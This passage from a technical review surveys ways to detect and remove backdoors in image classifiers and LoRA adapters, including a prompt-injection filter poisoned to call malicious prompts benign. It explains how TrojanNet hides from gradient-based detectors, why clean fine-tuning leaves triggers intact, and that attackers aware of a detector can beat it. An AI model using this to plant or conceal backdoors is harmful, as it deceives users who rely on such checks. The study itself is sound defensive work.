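Here p is the pattern, m is a mask that sets which pixels it replaces, and |m| is the size of the mask. L is the same kind of loss as in training, and λ controls how strongly the search favours small patterns. Getting the model to output an ordinary label usually takes a large pattern, because the pattern has to override what the image shows, whereas a label with a backdoor takes only something like the trigger. Neural Cleanse therefore flags a model if one label's pattern is unusually small compared with the others. The usual cut-off is an anomaly index of 2.

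Tang and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse and a related detector, NeuronInspect, on their traffic-sign classifiers. Both gave the BadNets and TrojanAttack models an index above 2. TrojanNet's index was close to that of a clean model.

Both detectors depend on gradients, which show how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Differentiating TrojanNet's equation, y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)(1 − h(x)), gives

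∂y/∂x = h ∂g/∂x + (g − f) ∂h/∂x + (1 − h) ∂f/∂x

On a clean image h is zero, so the first term disappears and the last is the gradient of the base model. Only the middle term could lead the search to the trigger, and Tang and colleagues report that training the side network to output values near zero on ordinary patches makes this term very small. This is partly because the side network ends in sigmoids. A sigmoid with output s has a slope of s(1 − s), so when its output is below 0.0001, it multiplies any gradient passing back through it by less than 0.0001. The search then follows the base model's gradient and finds a large pattern, as it would for a clean label.

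The test may also have been unfavourable to Neural Cleanse because Tang and colleagues used the settings from their main experiments, in which every label had a trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for one label that differs from the rest, so it would struggle with such a model even if its search for triggers worked. But they also show that the pattern reconstructed for a label with a trigger was as large as the pattern for a clean label, so the search seems to have failed too.

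They suggest examining hidden neurons instead. Their method searches for the smallest input that strongly activates each neuron, since a neuron that responds to a trigger should need only a few pixels. For one neuron in TrojanNet, the resulting pattern showed where the trigger goes. The result is preliminary, and anyone with enough access to try the method could also see the added branch in the model's graph.

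Trigger reconstruction may work better on adapters, where the backdoor can't be kept in a separate network. Lelle ran a small test of Neural Cleanse on six adapters for the prompt-injection filter, three clean and three poisoned. Text can't be changed in small steps as pixels can, so Lelle tried 64 random six-token phrases and then improved the best ones one token at a time. The score measured how far a phrase pushed malicious prompts towards "benign", and all three poisoned adapters scored higher than all three clean ones.

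Lelle calls this an easy test because the poisoned adapters had fully developed backdoors. But each adapter had only 15 altered examples in its training data, and adapters with that many in Lelle's main experiment had an average ASR of 31%. If the figure of 15 is right, the test was harder than Lelle suggests and the result is more impressive.

The same six adapters show how a detector can fail on a new kind of model. STRIP, which was designed for image classifiers, combines a triggered input with other content and measures how much the answers vary. It relies on a backdoor holding the answer fixed, so it treats low variation as suspicious. But Lelle's clean adapters kept answering "malicious" whatever text followed the prompt, while the poisoned ones switched between the labels. The published rule would have ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one.

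### Probing an adapter with many phrases

Lelle's main detector doesn't search for a trigger. It puts each phrase from a fixed list in front of malicious prompts and records how often the adapter calls them "benign". Two numbers summarise the results:

mean = the average rate over all the phrases

gap = the highest rate for any phrase − the mean

A narrow backdoor should produce a large gap, because one phrase works much better than the rest. A backdoor that responds to many related phrases should also raise the mean.

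Lelle tested this on 4 clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, whose training data had 15 to 24 altered examples. The full list had 21 phrases, including the trigger and five similar ones that cited other RFCs.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns show how many poisoned adapters scored above all four clean ones.

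| Phrases used | AUC, gap | AUC, mean | Caught by gap | Caught by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| All except the trigger | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| No RFC citations | 0.91 | 0.93 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The user doesn't need to guess the exact trigger if the list contains something similar. With no RFC citations in the list, the detector still caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters, mainly because citations of other technical authorities also activated the backdoor, though weakly. All the adapters it missed were trained on 19 or fewer altered examples, so their backdoors tended to be weaker.

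The detector raised no false alarms, but only because Lelle set the threshold just high enough to exclude the four clean adapters, so the result doesn't test how it would classify a new one. A fifth clean adapter from the same training process would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than the other four and causing a false alarm.

In Lelle's later data, a clean adapter trained as a control for the second trigger had a gap of 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025. Lelle used a longer list of phrases for that test, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but applied the same threshold to the poisoned adapters there. The margins are also narrow, since one extra mistake in 60 prompts raises a phrase's rate by 0.017.

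The second trigger, which claims an administrator's authorisation, was also much harder to detect when the list contained no similar phrases. The three poisoned adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while the clean one had a gap of 0.029. The mean did slightly better, as it was above the threshold of 0.008 for two poisoned adapters and right at it for the third, compared with 0.004 for the clean one. These adapters' backdoors worked on 67–90% of prompts with the trigger, so this detector can miss a strong backdoor if the list contains nothing like the trigger.

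The original thresholds also correctly classified every adapter Lelle tested on two other base models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. This is encouraging for detecting backdoors, but the tests provide little evidence about false alarms because each included only one clean adapter.

It is easy to decide what to measure when testing a filter with two labels, because an attacker benefits only when the filter wrongly outputs "benign". A backdoor in an adapter that generates free text could have almost any target output. A user who counted harmful answers would miss a backdoor that makes the model recommend a particular drug, even if the tested phrases included the trigger.

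### Measuring the weights

Lelle also tried to detect poisoned adapters without running them. For each matrix that the adapter changes, the method calculates the typical size of the change:

size = ‖BA‖ / √(number of rows × number of columns)

‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in BA. The detector's score is the standard deviation of ‖BA‖ across all 196 matrices, so it is higher when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others.

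On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this score perfectly separated the same 30 poisoned adapters from the same 4 clean ones. This is very unlikely to be chance, since a random ordering would put all four clean adapters at the bottom only about once in 46,000 times. But the two groups are close together, with clean scores from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and poisoned scores from 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴. By these figures, the gap between the groups is only about a third of the spread of the clean scores, although Lelle describes it as an order of magnitude larger than that spread.

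The score may respond to something other than a working backdoor. Adapters with 3, 5 and 10 altered examples scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the clean range, although their ASR was no higher than the baseline. A user might be happy to reject adapters that someone tried and failed to poison, but an honest publisher's dataset might also contain a few odd examples that raise the score. All four clean adapters were trained on one dataset with one set of options, so they don't rule this out.

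The method barely worked on Qwen 2.5 7B. Its AUC fell to 0.65 for 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, because the random seed affected the weights more than the altered examples did. The best of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tested had an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold with no false alarms.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the original score failed again, with an AUC of 0.56, but the average size of the changes separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. This is much weaker evidence than the first result because, with three adapters in each group, a statistic unrelated to the backdoor has a 1-in-20 chance of ranking all the poisoned ones highest. Among 19 such statistics, about one would do so by chance.

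The threshold also depends on rank. When Lelle applied the rank-16 threshold to other ranks, it flagged none of the six adapters at rank 8 and all six at rank 32, although half of each group was clean. A user can normally find an adapter's rank in the file that comes with it, but needs clean adapters of the same rank to set a new threshold. A user who trains those for the same task, as Lelle did, can use one of them instead of the downloaded adapter.

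### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to find the trigger itself without running the suspect model. The method starts by subtracting the weights of a clean model, fine-tuned from the same base, from those of the suspect. If ΔW is the difference for one matrix and x_k is the vector that the matrix typically receives for token k, the token's raw score is

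σ(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

This measures how much the matrix's response to the token has changed. To get x_k, the user runs the trusted base model on a few neutral openings, such as "In the year", each followed by the token.

The raw scores are of little use because they mostly reflect the base model. Even two unrelated clean models produced scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with the scores it gets in clean models:

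z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean models. The method takes each token's highest z in the first nine layers, ignores punctuation and short fragments, and returns the token that comes out on top.

Khilar tested the method on small language models that answered questions about capital cities. When given a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the models agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. For that trigger, the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Across two base models, it returned part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases.

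This result can't be due to chance, but the 14 models share only six trigger phrases, each made of two uncommon words and a colon. The altered examples made up 12.5% of the training data, about three times the share in Lelle's main experiment. All the models in these tests had at most half a billion weights. Khilar trained nearly all of those weights, freezing only the table of token vectors, and the tests included no adapters.

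The same calculation should be possible for an adapter, since its weight change is (α/r)BA. In the rank-one illustration, where the adapter adds b(a·x), the raw score would be

σ(k) = ‖b‖ × |a·x_k|

So the highest score would go to the token the adapter responds to most strongly. But in a real adapter, A starts from random values and may stay close to them. The adapter could then respond strongly to some tokens by chance. Those tokens would differ between adapters, so comparing it with clean adapters might not rule them out. The strong effect of the seed on Lelle's 7B adapters suggests this could be a problem.

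Khilar cites three studies that look for poisoned LoRA adapters from their weights alone: PEFTGuard (2025), Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues (2026), and Paul (2026). According to Khilar, such detectors reach an AUC of 1.00, but they are trained on both clean and poisoned adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. A model hub would have the resources to prepare such a collection, but most users wouldn't. The detectors also only label an adapter as clean or poisoned, without indicating what its trigger might be.

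Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also found the clearest differences between clean and poisoned adapters in later layers. On their measure of separation, two early layers scored 0.07 and 0.27, while layers 21 and 27 scored 0.74 to 0.79. Lelle's patching experiment also pointed to the middle and later layers. Khilar's method reads only early layers, and Khilar attributes the disagreement to the difference between adapters and full fine-tuning. Someone who adapts the method to LoRA would probably have to choose the layers again.

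Khilar's thresholds, like Lelle's, depend on how the clean models were trained. When Khilar used the highest z to decide whether a model had a backdoor, the method flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. When Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a standard size, the method no longer flagged those two models and still caught every backdoor in that test.

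Attackers who know how a detector works can defeat it, as Khilar confirmed for this one. Khilar also cites cryptographic proofs that, for some kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly instead of training them on altered data can plant backdoors that no efficient test could find.

### Removing a backdoor without deleting the module

A user who knows the trigger can block most attacks with a simple filter. In Khilar's tests with six triggers, deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced the average ASR from 100% to 5%. Clean accuracy stayed at 88%, partly because questions about capital cities rarely contain words like "ledger". The same filter would reduce accuracy more in an accountant's chatbot. Editing the weights to remove the model's response to the token did slightly worse, with an average ASR of 10% and accuracy of 86%.

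A user who doesn't know the trigger usually tries to remove the backdoor by training the model further on clean data. One pass left the ASR in Khilar's models at 99%. The rank-one illustration shows why this can happen. Training on a clean prompt such as (2, 1, 0) doesn't change b, because a·x is zero. It changes a only by a multiple of (2, 1, 0), so a's response to the trigger, the third number, is unchanged. Real models don't separate the trigger from ordinary content as completely, so further training sometimes works, as it did against the Shakespeare trigger in Qwen3 4B.

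*LoRA-Patch* takes a different approach, designed for adapters that make a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. It relies on earlier research showing that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds roughly to a direction in its internal vectors. For each layer, the method estimates this direction as

r = (average vector for harmful prompts) − (average vector for harmless prompts)

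It does this once for the trusted base model and once for the base model with the adapter. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were much further apart for five backdoored adapters than for one clean adapter. This comparison doesn't require a trigger. But it included only one clean adapter, so it isn't clear how often a clean adapter, such as one that trains a model to write crime fiction, would also shift the direction.

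The patch leaves the weights alone. While the model runs, it adds a fixed correction to the internal vector h in each of the last eight layers:

h′ = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction, and o is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to b. Both are scaled to length 1. So the patch mainly pushes the model towards refusing, and the second term adjusts the push to suit the adapter. Preparing the patch took about 15 seconds on Llama 3 8B.

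The table compares the patch with three other defences on adapters for school mathematics. Fine-tuning trains the adapter further on clean data, pruning removes some of the weights, and CROW uses clean data to make the model's layers behave more consistently. Each cell gives the ASR and then the accuracy on mathematics, both averaged over five attacks.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
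|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8%; 72.3% | 73.7%; 70.6% | 78.2%; 59.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 78.4%; 69.4% | 72.7%; 69.5% | 78.6%; 58.9% |
| Pruning | 80.2%; 71.9% | 75.0%; 68.7% | 75.8%; 59.1% |
| CROW | 74.6%; 69.6% | 71.7%; 70.4% | 78.6%; 56.7% |
| LoRA-Patch | 39.0%; 70.3% | 40.2%; 69.2% | 50.1%; 57.4% |

Fine-tuning and pruning hardly reduced the attack success rate, which sometimes rose slightly. LoRA-Patch lowered it much more, with a small average loss of accuracy, but still left at least half of the original rate. That may be enough for an attacker who can reword a request and try again until one attempt succeeds.

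The averages also cover a wide range of results. For the simplest attack on Llama 3 8B, which uses a fixed phrase as the trigger, the ASR fell from 72% to 22% and accuracy rose by one percentage point. For an attack with a multi-part trigger, the ASR fell from 83% to 46% and accuracy dropped from 75% to 67%.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from disabling the backdoor. The patch adds the same correction to every input, so it may make the model refuse harmful requests more often whether or not the trigger is present. Like other refusal-based measures, the ASR can't separate these effects without a baseline. More frequent refusals might still protect users, but the model could also refuse legitimate requests that only sound dangerous, which tests on school mathematics problems are unlikely to reveal.

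The method has no obvious use against backdoors that don't involve refusal, such as a poisoned filter that answers "benign" or a medical adapter that recommends the attacker's drug. Neither is complying with a harmful request, so pushing these models towards refusal would leave the false label or the advertisement in place, or might damage their ordinary answers.

### Combining parts of several models

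A user with two or more models for similar tasks can try to disable a backdoor by mixing the models' parts. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) take some weight matrices from one model and the rest from another. They argue that a backdoor depends on several parts working together, and that different attackers' backdoors rarely use the same parts.

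They analyse this for a network of two layers without nonlinear functions. If fine-tuning changes the layers W₁ and W₂ by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, its effect on the output is approximately

W₂ΔW₁x + ΔW₂W₁x

Averaging two models keeps half of each model's effect, while switching takes the first term from one model and the second from the other. Let p and q be the differences between the two models in the first and second terms. The combined model's distances from the two originals add up to ‖p + q‖ for averaging and ‖p‖ + ‖q‖ for switching. By the triangle inequality, the total for switching is never smaller.

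So switching moves the output at least as far from the backdoored models as averaging does. But the attack can still succeed, because the output can move a long way and still give the attacker's label. Switching also doesn't help if both models have identical backdoors, because p and q are then zero. This could happen with LoRATK, where an attacker adds the same backdoor to many adapters.

For larger networks, Li, Arora and colleagues search for ways to combine parts from different models, trying to avoid connecting parts from the same model. They then use 20 to 50 clean examples per class to choose among the combinations. They report better protection than averaging the models, including when some of the models share a backdoor. Two models can be enough, while averaging typically needs three to six.

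The analysis concerns changes to whole networks, but a user could also try switching with adapters, taking the attention matrices from one and the MLP matrices from another. Removing the MLP matrices disabled LoRATK's backdoor adapters, so replacing them could work well. Keeping the backdoored adapter's MLP matrices and replacing the rest would leave the backdoor in place, and the user wouldn't know in advance which adapter's MLP matrices to use. Switching also requires a second adapter for a similar task, whereas LoRA-Patch needs only the suspect adapter and its base model.

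### Checks before using an adapter

The user should download the base model from its developer and load the adapter into that copy from a file format that stores only numbers. The adapter file should contain only pairs of thin matrices, A and B, for layers that exist in the base model. These checks take little effort and exclude side networks and malicious code. Because they can't reveal a backdoor in A and B, it makes sense to keep the adapter separate from the base model so that the user can still inspect and delete it.

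Probing is the most useful check an ordinary user can do. It involves putting varied phrases in front of task inputs for which a particular answer would be dangerous, and checking whether the answers change. It is hard to predict which part of a trigger an adapter will respond to, so the phrases should include technical citations, claims of authority, common opening words and rare words. They should also include any text a stranger could easily insert into the real inputs. Running the same phrases on another adapter for the task gives a baseline for how many answers normally change. A phrase that changes most of the answers is a good reason to reject the adapter, but finding no such phrase is weak evidence that the adapter is safe.

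Weight statistics are more suitable for a hub, which can collect many clean adapters for each base model and rank. Even then, most alarms could be false. If 100 out of 100,000 adapters had backdoors, a detector that caught 85% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 85 backdoored adapters and 999 clean ones. The hub would have to examine the flagged adapters further, for instance by probing them, before warning anyone about them.

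High accuracy on ordinary inputs shouldn't reassure the user. Neither should further training on clean data or merging in a safety adapter, which left LoRATK's attack success rate above 90%. LoRA-Patch may be worth adding when the main worry is harmful requests, but it doesn't make an adapter with a known backdoor safe to use.

When a hidden failure would be serious, training a new adapter may be easier than checking someone else's. Lelle's filter needed only 546 public examples and 200 training steps. A user who trains the adapter no longer has to trust a publisher, but the people who supplied the examples could still have planted a backdoor, so the user should read the examples first. One person could read 546 short prompts in a day.
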